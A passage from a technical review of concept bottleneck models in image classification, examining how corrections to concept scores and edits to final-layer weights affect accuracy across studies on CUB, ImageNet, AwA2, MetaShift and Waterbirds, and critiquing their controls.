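For two datasets, Laguna and colleagues used no human concept labels. They took concepts that GPT-3 had generated for the label-free method, 143 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 100 for ImageNet. To decide whether an image had a concept, they compared its CLIP similarity to the concept's name with its similarity to a text for the concept's negation. They used the resulting labels to train the probes, guide the fine-tuning, and supply the correct values in the test.

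Under these conditions, corrections helped the untouched network, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, on CIFAR-10, and they helped the fine-tuned network more than the other models on both datasets. The comparison did not include a supervised bottleneck because retraining such a large backbone would have taken too much compute. Before corrections, the post-hoc bottleneck had the highest class AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.888 against 0.879 for the untouched network, although its concept scores agreed less well with CLIP's outputs (0.675 against 0.713).

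The corrections in this test are CLIP's labels for the image, which can improve a prediction even when they are wrong. Suppose CLIP marks "tail" as present in every picture of a cat. Entering that value for a close-up of a cat's face pushes the model towards "cat", and the test counts this as a success, although a person would see no tail in the picture. The improvement also doesn't require a person, since one could run CLIP alongside the network on every image and combine their outputs.

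The choice of concepts helped too. For ImageNet, the researchers sorted 4,751 candidates into 25 clusters and favoured the concepts in each that were most strongly associated with the class. The labelling also relies on CLIP's text encoder to interpret "not", which it may handle poorly, since CLIP barely distinguishes "on" from "beneath".

Laguna and colleagues conclude that their method works without a human-annotated validation set, but they have shown this only for corrections that come from CLIP. The label-free models of Skirzyński and colleagues also learned from CLIP, but they got worse when corrected with true labels. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that corrections work best when they come from the same source as the training labels. A user who wants to fix CLIP's mistakes needs corrections from another source, and those may work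 less well.

### A mixture of interpretable experts

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) had already reported large gains from corrections on a trained backbone in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*. Their method splits the images among several small models, called experts, that use logical rules to predict the class from concepts. A selector sends some images to the first expert. The rest go to a residual network, from which the method extracts the next expert. This repeats until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. Later experts get the images left over from earlier ones, and the original network tends to do badly on those as well.

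On CUB, with a vision transformer as the backbone, correcting the 20 concepts that carried the most weight in an expert's rules raised accuracy from 91% to 96% for images handled by the last two of six experts. Human attribute labels both trained the concept scores and supplied the corrections, so this result is not evidence about label-free models.

Ghosh and colleagues give no baseline for that gain. They say, correctly, that the other models cannot pick out the harder images, but they could still have run those models on the images that the mixture picked out. The starting figure of 91% is also puzzling, because it matches the experts' accuracy over all the images they cover. Either the "harder" images weren't harder for the experts, or the percentages describe the whole mixture.

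On all images, the mixture did better under corrections than both the supervised and the post-hoc models. The table shows how the models performed on CUB before any correction.

| Model | ResNet-101 backbone | Vision transformer backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88% | 92% |
| Supervised bottleneck | 65% | 86% |
| Supervised, with logical rules | 71% | 88% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 76% | 85% |
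| Post-hoc, with logical rules | 80% | 89% |
| Post-hoc, with residual path | 85% | 91% |
| Mixture of experts | 86% | 91% |

The mixture's accuracy figures exclude the images that no expert covers, which make up 10% of images with the ResNet and 5% with the transformer. Including those images through the final residual lowers accuracy to 84% with the ResNet and 90% with the transformer.

Ghosh and colleagues credit the mixture's advantage to its experts, which use different concepts for different images of the same species. They also measured how much accuracy the transformer-based models lost after setting the ten most important concepts to zero. The mixture's accuracy dropped by 53%, compared with 42% for the post-hoc bottleneck with rules and 28% for the supervised one. When a model depends this heavily on its top concepts, correcting them will also change its predictions a lot, whether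 or not the corrections are right.

The experiment also excluded the hardest concepts, because the experts could use a concept only if the model predicted it with an accuracy or AUROC above 0.7 on validation images. That rule would have excluded the robots' knees, even though correct answers about knees accounted for much of the gain in the supervised robot model.

### What the comparisons isolate

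The 2023 and 2024 studies show that a bottleneck added to a finished backbone can respond well to corrections when it has true concept labels. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also makes an already trained bottleneck respond much better to corrections, without retraining the backbone, by adding a small module that learns how the concepts vary together. Label-free models therefore don't fail just because they are built post hoc. True labels don't always prevent such failures, which also occur with the incomplete synthetic data and the x-rays.

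It is harder to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from missing labels, partly because the results depend so much on the backbone. In Ghosh and colleagues' table, the post-hoc bottleneck is 11 points ahead of the supervised one with the ResNet and 1 point behind with the transformer. Laguna and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for their photographs of animals and birds, and a stronger backbone might have changed the result.

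*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses the same CLIP backbone for all the models. On CUB, the label-free bottleneck reached 80% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network, while the post-hoc and supervised bottlenecks both reached 65%. But the supervised model had only 32 coarse concepts, such as whether a wing is light or dark, while the label-free model had its usual list of concepts generated by a language model, so the concept lists may explain much of the difference.

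Their study could have compared corrections on a shared backbone, but they left the label-free model out of those tests. They explain that Oikarinen and colleagues had said little about correcting concepts, and that such models "do not easily support interventions".

The studies also differ in how they chose which concepts to correct. Laguna and colleagues mostly corrected random concepts on every image, Ghosh and colleagues corrected the most heavily weighted ones, and Skirzyński and colleagues corrected those most likely to change the prediction. On AwA2, Laguna and colleagues found that correcting the most uncertain concepts first helped their untouched network more than correcting random ones. The order made no difference on the synthetic data, where all concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

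AUROC can miss errors that corrections introduce. If corrections raise every image's score for "Drent" by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but many robots may cross the cut-off and get the wrong label. Such shifts could account for some of the damage that Skirzyński and colleagues found in label-free models, and Laguna and colleagues' curves would not have revealed them.

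## Models trained for better concept alignment and their response to corrections

If corrections fail because the scores don't match the named concepts, training the model to match them better should help. Researchers have tried this with a limited number of human labels and with labels from an object detector. It is less clear whether corrections then work, because one study never overwrites a score and another uses corrections that may reveal the class.

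### Realigning CLIP's scores with human labels

After finding that CLIP's concept scores often disagree with expert labels, Selvaraj and colleagues tried to correct the scores. They leave CLIP frozen and add a learned term to each score. This term is a linear projection of CLIP's features for small patches of the image, averaged over the image. A linear final layer predicts the class from the adjusted scores.

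Training minimises the sum of three losses. One is the ordinary classification loss. Another, the contrastive loss, needs class labels but no concept labels. Each training batch contains pairs of images, with a different class for each pair. For image i and its partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cₘ)/τ) ]

where C is an image's list of concept scores, sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is small when an image's scores resemble its partner's more than those of any other image.

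The third loss applies only to images with human concept labels. It passes the scores and the 0-or-1 labels through a softmax and penalises the absolute difference between the two results. The labelled images move the scores for their species closer to the true values, and the contrastive loss spreads the change to unlabelled images of the same species.

Adding the same amount to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output, so the third loss is zero whenever the scores equal the labels plus a constant. A present concept then scores exactly 1 more than an absent one on the same image. This partly solves the problem of which number means "present", because a user could mark an absent concept as present by adding 1 to its score. However, the other two losses pull the scores away from this scale.

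| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 (30% of labels) | 24.43% → 63.53% | 75.84% → 81.45% |
| AwA2 | 10 (1.4%) | 49.02% → 81.13% | 90.14% → 93.2% |
| RIVAL | 8 (0.1%) | 58.85% → 77.48% | 95.63% → 98.47% |

Even nine labelled photographs per species require 561,600 separate answers, because there are 200 species and 312 attributes. The benefit of realignment carries over to other networks. A ResNet-18 bottleneck trained on the realigned scores reached a concept accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 16.5% for one trained on CLIP's raw similarities.

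Some of the rise in concept accuracy may come from the change of scale. Raw CLIP similarities are close together, so a cut-off that suits scores with a gap of 1 between present and absent would suit them badly. The contrastive loss also rewards the model for giving all tiger cats similar scores, whether or not their tails are in the frame, a fault that CLIP's raw similarities already had. Concept accuracy can miss this. On AwA2, all images of a species share the same labels, so ignoring differences between those images doesn't lower concept accuracy. Selvaraj and colleagues don't run a within-class test, which would show whether the fault got better or worse.

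### Adding concepts for confusable birds

Selvaraj and colleagues then carried out what they call a class-level intervention. They ran the realigned model on the CUB test set, counted how often it mistook each species for every other species, and picked the two pairs it confused most often, which were California and western gulls, and common and Arctic terns. The two species in each pair had nearly identical concept scores and nearly identical average true labels, so correcting the scores would probably not have helped much.

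The researchers therefore added 128 concepts from *Language in a Bottle*, 32 for each of the four species, bringing the total from 312 to 440. They scored the new concepts with raw CLIP similarities and added a linear layer that used these scores to adjust the logits of the four species. They then trained the old and new layers together on the training images.

| | Test images | Errors before | Errors after |
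|---|---|---|---|
| California gull | 30 | 27 | 14 |
| Western gull | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Common tern | 30 | 21 | 11 |
| Arctic tern | 29 | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy on all species | | 81.45% | 82.57% |

Choosing species by their errors on the test set and then measuring improvement on the same images inflates the gain, because some of a model's worst errors are accidents of one training run and almost any retraining would remove a few. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The model improved on both gull species, whereas merely shifting the boundary between them would have improved results on one and worsened them on the other. Choosing the pairs on separate validation images would have avoided the problem.

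A bigger weakness is the lack of a control in which the old layer is retrained without the new concepts. The four species account for 30 fewer errors, but a 1.12-point rise in accuracy on CUB's 5,794 test images means about 65 fewer errors overall. More than half of the improvement therefore came from other species, for which the new layer adds nothing to the logit. Some of those birds may previously have been mistaken for one of the four. Others may have benefited because the old layer received more training, which the control would have tested.

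The gain, whatever its size, comes from a procedure closer to extending the concept list and refitting the final layer than to correcting concepts, because nobody supplies a concept value for any image. Selvaraj and colleagues had a model with much better concept accuracy and the true labels needed to correct it, but they don't report doing so.

### Raising every concept marked as present

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does test changes to the scores, on the full ImageNet and CUB test sets. Its model puts two trained layers on top of a frozen CLIP. One turns the image embedding into concept scores s, and the other turns the embedding of a class name into a matching list t. After setting negative values to zero, the model calculates

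logit = constant × (sum of the five largest products sᵢtᵢ) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

The class's list t thus takes the place of a row of weights in an ordinary final layer. The image layer learns from yes-or-no labels produced by OWLv2, an object detector that accepts text queries. The text layer learns from similarities between concept names and class names.

The edit applies the offset mentioned earlier to concepts chosen using the detector's labels. The offset's size is 0.5, 1 or 2 times δ, where δ is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept scores (6.60 on ImageNet and 2.24 on CUB). Rescaling the scores afterwards can't change the predicted class because ‖s‖ is the same for every class.

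| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Add 0.5δ to marked concepts | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Add 1δ | 84.69% | 77.22% |
| Add 2δ | 77.26% | 71.74% |
| Replace all scores with the marks (1 or 0) | 49.41% | 58.64% |
| Keep only the scores of marked concepts | 50.73% | 52.50% |
| Add 0.5δ, marks shuffled | 81.08% | 53.54% |

At 0.5δ, the edit fixed 41% of the errors on ImageNet and broke 2.7% of the correct predictions. On CUB it fixed 61% and broke 9.9%. The researchers compared the three strengths on the same test images and highlighted the best, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. At 1δ, nearly all the gain on CUB disappears, and at 2δ both models do worse than with no edit.

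Replacing all the scores with the marks lowers accuracy by 32 points on ImageNet, which is consistent with the damage to the robot models when they were given their own thresholded answers. The offset avoids this because it adds to the original scores instead of replacing them. But it raises marked concepts that the model already scored highly and never lowers a score, so it isn't a correction in the usual sense.

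It therefore can't directly fix an error caused by a falsely high score. In one such case, the model predicted "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image had no such sign. The researchers left the image's score alone and set the concept's weight for "barbershop" to zero. In another case, "a customer" had a higher weight for "barbershop" than for "barber chair". Making the two weights equal fixed five predictions and broke two in a sample of 100 images.

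To test whether it matters which concepts are raised, the researchers shuffled the marks across concepts, using five random seeds. The shuffle preserves the number of marks on each image and the overall distribution of concept frequencies. Accuracy with shuffled marks was 6.0 points lower on ImageNet and 29.6 points lower on CUB than with the real ones. The gain thus depends on which concepts the edit raises, not just how many.

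### Class information in the "present" marks

Shuffling can't rule out that the marks reveal the class, because the queries to OWLv2 differ between images. For each training image, the researchers query OWLv2 only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's true class. Every other concept counts as absent, even if it is clearly visible. They give no separate procedure for test images, so those marks presumably come from the same kind of query.

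Suppose two species of gull both have white heads, but the language model listed "a white head" only for the second. Pictures of the second species usually get that mark, but pictures of the first never do, because nobody checks for it. The mark then separates the two species although both have white heads. As a result, the marks together can reveal the species even if every mark is true.

In a human check of 453 image–concept pairs, people agreed with 90.7% of the sampled marks. But 72.9% of the sampled high-scoring concepts that weren't on the true class's list were also present in the picture, so a missing mark often means only that the concept wasn't on that list.

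The formula for leakage in a concept score can be adapted to describe leakage in a correction. If A is the set of marks, C is what the picture really shows and Y is the class, the excess class information is

I(Y; A | C)

This is zero if the marks depend only on what the picture shows. It is positive in the gull example because the marks differ between the species even when C is the same. A correction may still carry a lot of legitimate information about the class. Espinosa Zarlenga describes correction as a way to give the model prior knowledge that would be hard to convey by altering pixels, such as a radiologist's observation of bone spurs. The radiologist can see bone spurs without knowing the grade of arthritis in the dataset, but someone using the offset edit on a new photograph would already have to know the class to choose the right list of questions.

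Another experiment in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* indicates how much the list alone helps. On an ImageNet model trained in the same way, the researchers deleted the score of every concept that wasn't on the true class's list, left the other scores unchanged, and used none of the detector's answers. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the offset. The researchers call this a diagnostic and warn against treating it as a way to make predictions without annotations.

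The offset's gain may not come entirely from the list. Keeping only the marked concepts gave 50.73% accuracy, far below the 86.46% from keeping the whole list, so the detector must leave many useful concepts on the list unmarked, and the marks therefore carry less information than the full list.

The value of the list also depends on how the model was trained. In a second version, the researchers ignored off-list concepts during training instead of treating them as absent. Deleting the off-list scores in this version lowered accuracy from 81.44% to 80.86%. They recommend this version when concept labels are incomplete, but they report the offset test only for the main version, which benefits from the list. Repeating the test on the second version would help show how much of the gain depends on class information.

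Shuffling the marks destroys both the facts about the picture and the clues to its class, so it can't separate these two sources of the gain. A more direct control would give each photograph the marks of another photograph of the same class. Any gain that remained would come from the class, and the rest from details of the individual picture. Querying the detector with one fixed concept list for all images would also remove the problem.

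### Better-organised features in supervised models

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* tests on CUB, AwA2 and the face dataset CelebA whether a bottleneck responds more strongly to corrections when its internal features are better organised. All its models learn from human concept labels, which avoid the problem of class-specific questions. The results can therefore suggest a mechanism but don't show how label-free models behave.

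The researchers sort the filters of one convolutional layer, which are units that each respond to a visual pattern, into 16 groups that tend to activate together. They then calculate how strongly each filter's activity correlates with each concept's labels, ignoring the sign. Two measures describe the result:

- Group coherence compares each filter's correlation with its group's main concept to its strongest correlation with any concept. A filter that correlates 0.2 with "red wing", the main concept of its group, and 0.4 with "black bill" scores 0.5.
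- Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. If 4 of the 10 filters relevant to "red wing" are in that group, coverage is 0.4.

The integrity score is the square root of mean coherence times mean coverage, with coherence averaged over groups and coverage over concepts. For example, a mean coherence of 0.75 and a mean coverage of 0.4 give a score of about 0.55.

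To raise the score, the researchers add a training term that rewards each filter for being more similar to filters in its group than to those outside it. They compare this regularised model with an ordinary supervised bottleneck and with CEM.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | CEM | Regularised bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.617 |
| CelebA | 0.341 | 0.367 | 0.403 |
| AwA2 | 0.406 | 0.353 | 0.439 |

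They then replace the predicted concepts with true values in one test and wrong values in another. On CUB, the regularised model gains more than CEM from true values and loses more from wrong ones, and the other datasets show a similar pattern. The researchers conclude from such comparisons that higher scores go with stronger responses, but they trained each model only once.

The ordinary bottleneck doesn't fit this conclusion well. It gains at least as much from true values as the regularised model does, despite a lower integrity score on all three datasets. On CelebA, its score is the lowest of the three models. The regularised model contrasts most clearly with CEM, but CEM also has a different architecture, so its weaker response may have nothing to do with how the filters are organised.

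In the ordinary and regularised models, the final layer receives only the concept values, so the filters no longer affect the prediction once a user has replaced every value. Any difference in the total gain must then come from the final layer or from the starting accuracy, which on CUB was 65.3% for the ordinary bottleneck and 68.7% for the regularised one. If both reached the same accuracy after full correction, the ordinary bottleneck would have gained 3.4 points more because it started lower. Filter organisation can matter more when a user corrects only some concepts, because the filters still determine the other values.

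The training term would also be hard to apply to post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks. It works by changing the backbone's filters, which these models leave frozen, and computing the integrity score requires concept labels.

### Which gains survive a control

The wrong values in the integrity study act as a control, like the shuffled marks in the offset test. In both cases, accuracy depends on the content of the edit as well as on whether someone changed the scores. The class-level gain on gulls and terns has no comparable control.

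Neither control shows that the benefit comes from facts about the individual picture. AwA2's labels describe the species, so the true values are nearly enough to identify it. The detector's marks have a similar problem because the detector's questions depend on the species. This objection applies less to CelebA, whose labels describe individual faces, and the supervised models responded to corrections there too. There is no equivalent result for the multimodal model.

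The number of concepts that change at once also matters. The offset test raises every marked concept together, while a user might mark only one or two. Verghese and colleagues showed that partial corrections can do harm and that corrections tend to be more harmful when the concept list is incomplete. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* tests partial corrections more directly, correcting randomly chosen groups of related concepts one after another and averaging over five repeats. In its low-leakage supervised models, accuracy rose with each additional group. The multimodal model's 5.3-point gain on ImageNet isn't broken down by how many concepts were corrected, so it doesn't show the effect of a single accurate mark.

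## Weight edits against a spurious concept known in advance

A correction replaces the model's concept score on each image with another number, and much of the harm described so far came from that replacement number. Deleting a concept avoids most of that harm. If someone sets the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", the dog score stops contributing to the table logit, whether it was high, low or wrong. Nobody has to look at the images or decide which score means that a dog is present.

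Weight edits don't completely avoid the problem of choosing a value. In a linear final layer, zeroing a concept's weight in every class gives the same predictions as setting its score to 0 on every image. Setting the score to another constant c would add w(k,i) × c to the logit of class k. A badly chosen c can therefore make one class too likely, but adjusting that class's bias term repairs this because the shift is the same for every image. A correction uses one value for "present" and another for "absent", so a bad choice shifts the logits of different images in different directions, and no single adjustment undoes that.

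Deleting a concept requires knowing that it shouldn't affect the model's prediction. In the best-known test, the experimenters knew this because they had built the misleading pattern into the training data themselves.

### Tables photographed with dogs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used MetaShift, a collection of image sets that Weixin Liang and James Zou made to study how changes in an object's surroundings affect classifiers. In one scenario, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, so the model can learn to treat dogs as evidence for tables. The test pictures show tables without dogs. The editor knows about the pattern and sets the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero.

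The model chooses between five classes, which in this scenario are beach, computer, motorcycle, stove and table. A second group of scenarios uses airplane, bed, car, cow and keyboard. In each scenario, the surroundings change for only one class, called the shifted class. The ten scenarios have only five different shifted classes between them, and "table" is the shifted class in four scenarios.

In the dog scenario, the tables in the test images appear with cats, a detail found only in the appendix. The change of surroundings is therefore smaller than "dog" to "no dog" suggests, because a cat may well raise the score for "dog".

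The concept vectors came from labelled example images, not from CLIP's text encoder, and the backbone was a ResNet trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50 in the main text, ResNet-18 in the appendix). The results are therefore evidence about concepts with labelled examples. They carry over to text-derived concepts only if the text-derived scores isolate "dog" equally well.

### Pruning and renormalisation

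The researchers tried two edits. The first, pruning, sets the weight of the spurious concept to zero for the shifted class:

w̃ᵢ = 0

The second also enlarges the weights that remain. If P is the set of pruned concepts and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + ‖w_P‖₁ / ‖w_R‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For simplicity, the researchers consider only positive weights. The class ends up with the same total weight as before, spread over fewer concepts. They added this step because pruning a large weight leaves the class at a disadvantage against the other four.

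In an invented example, the class "table" has weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on the concepts "dog", "wood" and "plate". Pruning "dog" leaves weights that total 0.6, so renormalisation multiplies them by 1 + 0.9/0.6 = 2.5, which gives 1.0 for "wood" and 0.5 for "plate". Suppose a test picture of a table scores 0.2 for "dog", 1.0 for "wood" and 0.5 for "plate", and its logit for "stove" is 0.8. Before the edit, the table logit is 0.68, so the model wrongly predicts "stove". Pruning alone lowers the table logit to 0.50, further below the stove logit. Renormalisation raises it to 1.25, and the model predicts "table".

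Pruning lowered the table logit because the dog score was positive on a picture without a dog. The edit changes the logit by −w × s, where s is the score, so it raises the table logit only when s is negative. Post-hoc scores have no natural zero, so a picture without a dog may still have a positive dog score, especially if it contains a cat.

The edit also does not change the other classes' weights. If the model learned a negative weight on "dog" for "stove", the choice between a table and a stove still depends on the dog score after pruning.

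### The ten scenarios

The table gives the average accuracy over the ten scenarios. For the last column, the researchers trained the model further on some images from the test setting and tested it on others.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual path | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual path | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

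Without the residual path, the full edit gains 9.4 points, nearly half of what fine-tuning gains, and it uses no images from the test setting. That is a good result for changing one row of weights. Pruning alone gains only 3.0 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement appears only after renormalisation.

The separate scenarios make pruning look weaker still. These are the results without the residual path:

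| Class and training surroundings | Test surroundings | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, dogs | Cats | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Bed, cats | Dogs | 68.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Table, dogs | Cats | 52.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Table, cats | Dogs | 66.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Table, books | Dogs | 60.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
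| Table, books | Cats | 62.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Car, dogs | Cats | 71.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Car, cats | Dogs | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Cow, dogs | Cats | 77.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Keyboard, dogs | Cats | 62.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |

The pruned column averages 67.7%, not the 68.6% in the paper's summary, so the average gain from pruning is 1.9 points. Most of that comes from one scenario, cars with cats, where accuracy rose by 14 points. Accuracy fell in three scenarios and didn't change in two. Each scenario has about 50 test images, so the 2-point gain from pruning "dog" for "table" is one more image classified correctly. The standard error of the 1.9-point average, calculated from the ten differences, is about 1.7, so pruning alone may have no effect on average. The gain with renormalisation is much more reliable, at 9.3 points with a standard error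 of 2.5.

The source of that gain is clearest when the model trained on tables with books is tested on tables with dogs. Pruning lowered accuracy from 60% to 58%, and renormalisation then raised it to 78%. This could mean that the remaining concepts are good evidence for tables once they have enough weight. It could also mean that the model had predicted "table" too rarely in unfamiliar surroundings, in which case anything that raised the score for "table" would have helped. Multiplying the weights by the same factor without deleting "book", or raising the constant term for "table", would separate these explanations. The paper reports no such control, so the results don't establish that removing the spurious concept caused most of the gain.

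Beds with dogs show the opposite problem. Neither edit changed the accuracy, possibly because the sparse final layer gave "dog" no weight for "bed". Fine-tuning still gained 16 points. If the weight was zero, the changed surroundings must have hurt the model through other concepts, perhaps ones that overlap with "dog", and editing "dog" could not have helped.

### Do the other classes lose accuracy?

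Renormalisation raises the table logit on every picture with positive scores for the remaining concepts, including pictures of other things. In the invented example, suppose a picture of a stove in a kitchen with wooden cupboards scores 0 for "dog", 0.7 for "wood" and 0.6 for "plate". The edit raises its table logit from 0.40 to 1.0. This is above the stove logit of 0.8, so the model now misclassifies the picture as a table.

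The appendix doesn't report results for the other four classes in the ten scenarios. The accuracies appear to cover only the shifted class, since they move in steps of one image in 50 (slightly larger for some cars and cows), not one in 250. If so, an edit that made the model predict the shifted class for every image would have scored 100%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues do report accuracy over all five classes in a later test, where people chose the concepts to remove, and it mostly rose. But the editors in that test only pruned. They did not use the step that brings most of the gain in the ten scenarios, which is also the step most likely to lower accuracy on the other classes, so its effect on those classes is unknown.

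### Why the residual path halves some gains

With the residual path, the full edit gains 5.8 points instead of 9.3. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected this, because information about the spurious concept may remain in the residual. This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, because the residual changes the gap that an edit has to close and may do so with information about dogs or with something else.

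In one scenario, all the training keyboards appeared with dogs. On keyboards with cats, the model without a residual path got 62% right and the model with one got 40%. Pruning and renormalisation raised the residual model's accuracy to 56%, still below the other model's unedited 62%, while fine-tuning raised it to 94%. In another scenario, where tables appeared with books in training and with cats in testing, the residual path instead raised unedited accuracy from 62% to 76%. Over all ten scenarios, the unedited models are equally accurate on average, so the residual path, which adds 16 points on CIFAR-100, gave no average benefit when the surroundings changed.

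(The fine-tuned figures for the residual model average 84.5% in the appendix, not 86.1%. The paper's stated gain of 19.0 points fits the lower figure.)

### Changing two weights to fix one ImageNet error

In the original label-free paper, Oikarinen and colleagues based their manual edits on their ImageNet model's mistakes, not on a known shortcut. They sorted the mistakes into four types: wrong or ambiguous labels, missing concepts, wrong concept scores, and wrong weights. They made edits only in response to the last type, where the label was clear and the highest-scoring concepts matched the picture.

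One such picture showed a hamper that the model classified as a shopping basket. The picture's highest-scoring concepts were mostly kinds of basket and rope. The researchers concluded that hampers are woven more often than shopping baskets, so they edited the concept "made of rope or string". As in the grasshopper example, they raised its weight for "hamper" by Δw and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount.

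The size of the change follows from the picture. If the wrong class leads by Δa, the concept's score is s, and the editor wants the right class to win by a margin b, then

Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the edit moves both logits. The researchers usually chose b between 0.2 and 2. With a lead of 1.0, a margin of 0.2 and a score of 3, Δw is 0.2, which is a large change in a layer whose biggest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1. The formula favours concepts with a high score on this picture because they need the smallest weight change, which affects other pictures least.

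Five edits of this kind changed ten of about 4.5 million weights, 34,550 of which were non-zero. Accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, with 38 predictions fixed and 17 broken. The researchers point out that the ten edited classes have only 500 validation images in total, so the net gain of 21 amounts to 4.2 percentage points on those classes. That figure holds only if all the changes fell within the ten classes, but the edits can also affect whether an image from another class is mistaken for a hamper.

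The paper doesn't state whether the five pictures that prompted the edits came from the validation set. If they did, five of the 38 fixes were guaranteed, because Δw was calculated to flip those pictures. Excluding them would leave 33 fixes against 17 breakages, still a respectable ratio.

The way the researchers selected the edits is a more serious concern. They describe these five as the beneficial ones they found in a quick exploration, and don't report how many others they tried. Keeping the edits that do well on a set of images and reporting accuracy on the same images overstates the gain. They could have avoided this by choosing the edits on half the validation set and scoring them on the other half.

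### Letting a vision-language model propose the weights

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to choose the weights. The bottleneck starts without a list of names and uses matrix factorisation to find recurring directions in the backbone's embeddings. A person then names a direction by looking at the images that activate it most.

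The design has an advantage for weight edits that the paper doesn't discuss. Each concept score passes through a gate,

π(x) = max(0, score(x) − o)

where o is a threshold that the model learns for each concept. A concept whose score is below its threshold contributes exactly zero. On ImageNet, about 21 of 3,000 concepts are active for a typical image. Editing a weight therefore has no effect at all on most images. In a label-free bottleneck, by contrast, nearly every concept has a non-zero score on every image, so an edit shifts the logit everywhere.

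The researchers labelled all the concepts for the first ten ImageNet classes by hand. They gave GPT-4o a misclassified image, its top concepts and their weights, and asked for new weights that would correct the prediction without affecting other images. In one case, an image of an electric ray had a logit of 1.65 for its own class and 1.97 for "stingray".

GPT-4o's proposed changes were often too large and broke predictions that had been correct. Schrodi and colleagues therefore searched for the best strength β, between 0 and 1, at which to apply each change. They ran this search on the test set and describe the result as an upper bound. A search on the training set also always fixed the picture that prompted the edit, but it sometimes caused errors on other pictures.

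They show two successful edits but don't report overall accuracy or how many predictions the edits fixed and broke. Their results therefore can't be compared with those of Oikarinen and colleagues, who fixed 38 predictions and broke 17. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can suggest which weights to change. Its suggestions for how much to change them were poor, which is unsurprising because it saw only one image and the right amount depends on all the others.

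### Turning down the background in Waterbirds

Waterbirds-100 is a standard test for shortcuts like the dog-and-table one. Its two classes are waterbirds, which always appear against water in training, and landbirds, which always appear against land. In the standard test images, each kind of bird appears equally often against both backgrounds, so a model that recognises only backgrounds does no better than guessing. The spurious concepts, such as "ocean" or "forest", are easy to name.

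Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, borrowed this test for a bottleneck that doesn't use CLIP. A small network maps the features of a frozen image classifier into the embedding space of a sentence encoder. It learns to do this by reproducing the classifier's own class probabilities from the similarities between images and class names. Both the concept scores and the final layer then come from text embeddings:

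score of concept i = f̃ · cᵢ

weight of concept i for class k = cᵢ · uₖ

Here f̃ is the mapped image, cᵢ is the embedding of the concept's name, and uₖ is the embedding of a phrase such as "an image of a waterbird". The final layer is not trained. A concept gets a large weight for a class if its name is close in meaning to the class's name.

The researchers tried two edits on five versions of the model, each with a different backbone. One edit set the scores of all bird concepts to zero, which should lower accuracy. The other kept the bird concepts and multiplied the scores of all other (background) concepts by 0.1, which should raise accuracy. Because the final layer is linear, this is equivalent to cutting the background concepts' weights by 90% in both classes.

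| Backbone | Unedited | Bird concepts set to zero | Other concepts multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT-B/16 | 54.29% | 41.43% | 58.57% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 53.57% | 42.14% | 59.29% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.57% | 42.86% | 58.57% |
| DINOv2 | 52.86% | 43.57% | 59.29% |
| BeiT-L/16 | 52.86% | 44.29% | 58.57% |

All the changes go in the expected direction, but they are small. The test used 140 images, 70 per class, so reducing the weight on the background corrected a net six to nine classifications. The results are consistent across the five backbones, but all five were tested on the same 140 images, so they don't count as five independent tests.

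Sammani and colleagues take the low starting accuracy as a sign that the models rely on the background. A model that relied only on the background would score about 50% on evenly mixed backgrounds, but so would a model that could barely tell waterbirds from landbirds from any cue. Without the bird concepts, accuracy drops to between 41% and 44%, so the remaining concepts favor the wrong class somewhat more often than the right one. That would suggest a background effect if most of the 140 birds appear against the other class's usual background, but the paper doesn't report how many do.

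The source of the bias is also uncertain. The 140 test images come from ImageNet, and the classifier is built from two phrases and a concept list. The procedure as described does not use the Waterbirds training images. If "water" has a large weight for "waterbird", this is probably because the names are similar. The edit then removes an association between words, which is useful but not the same as undoing something a model learned from misleading photographs.
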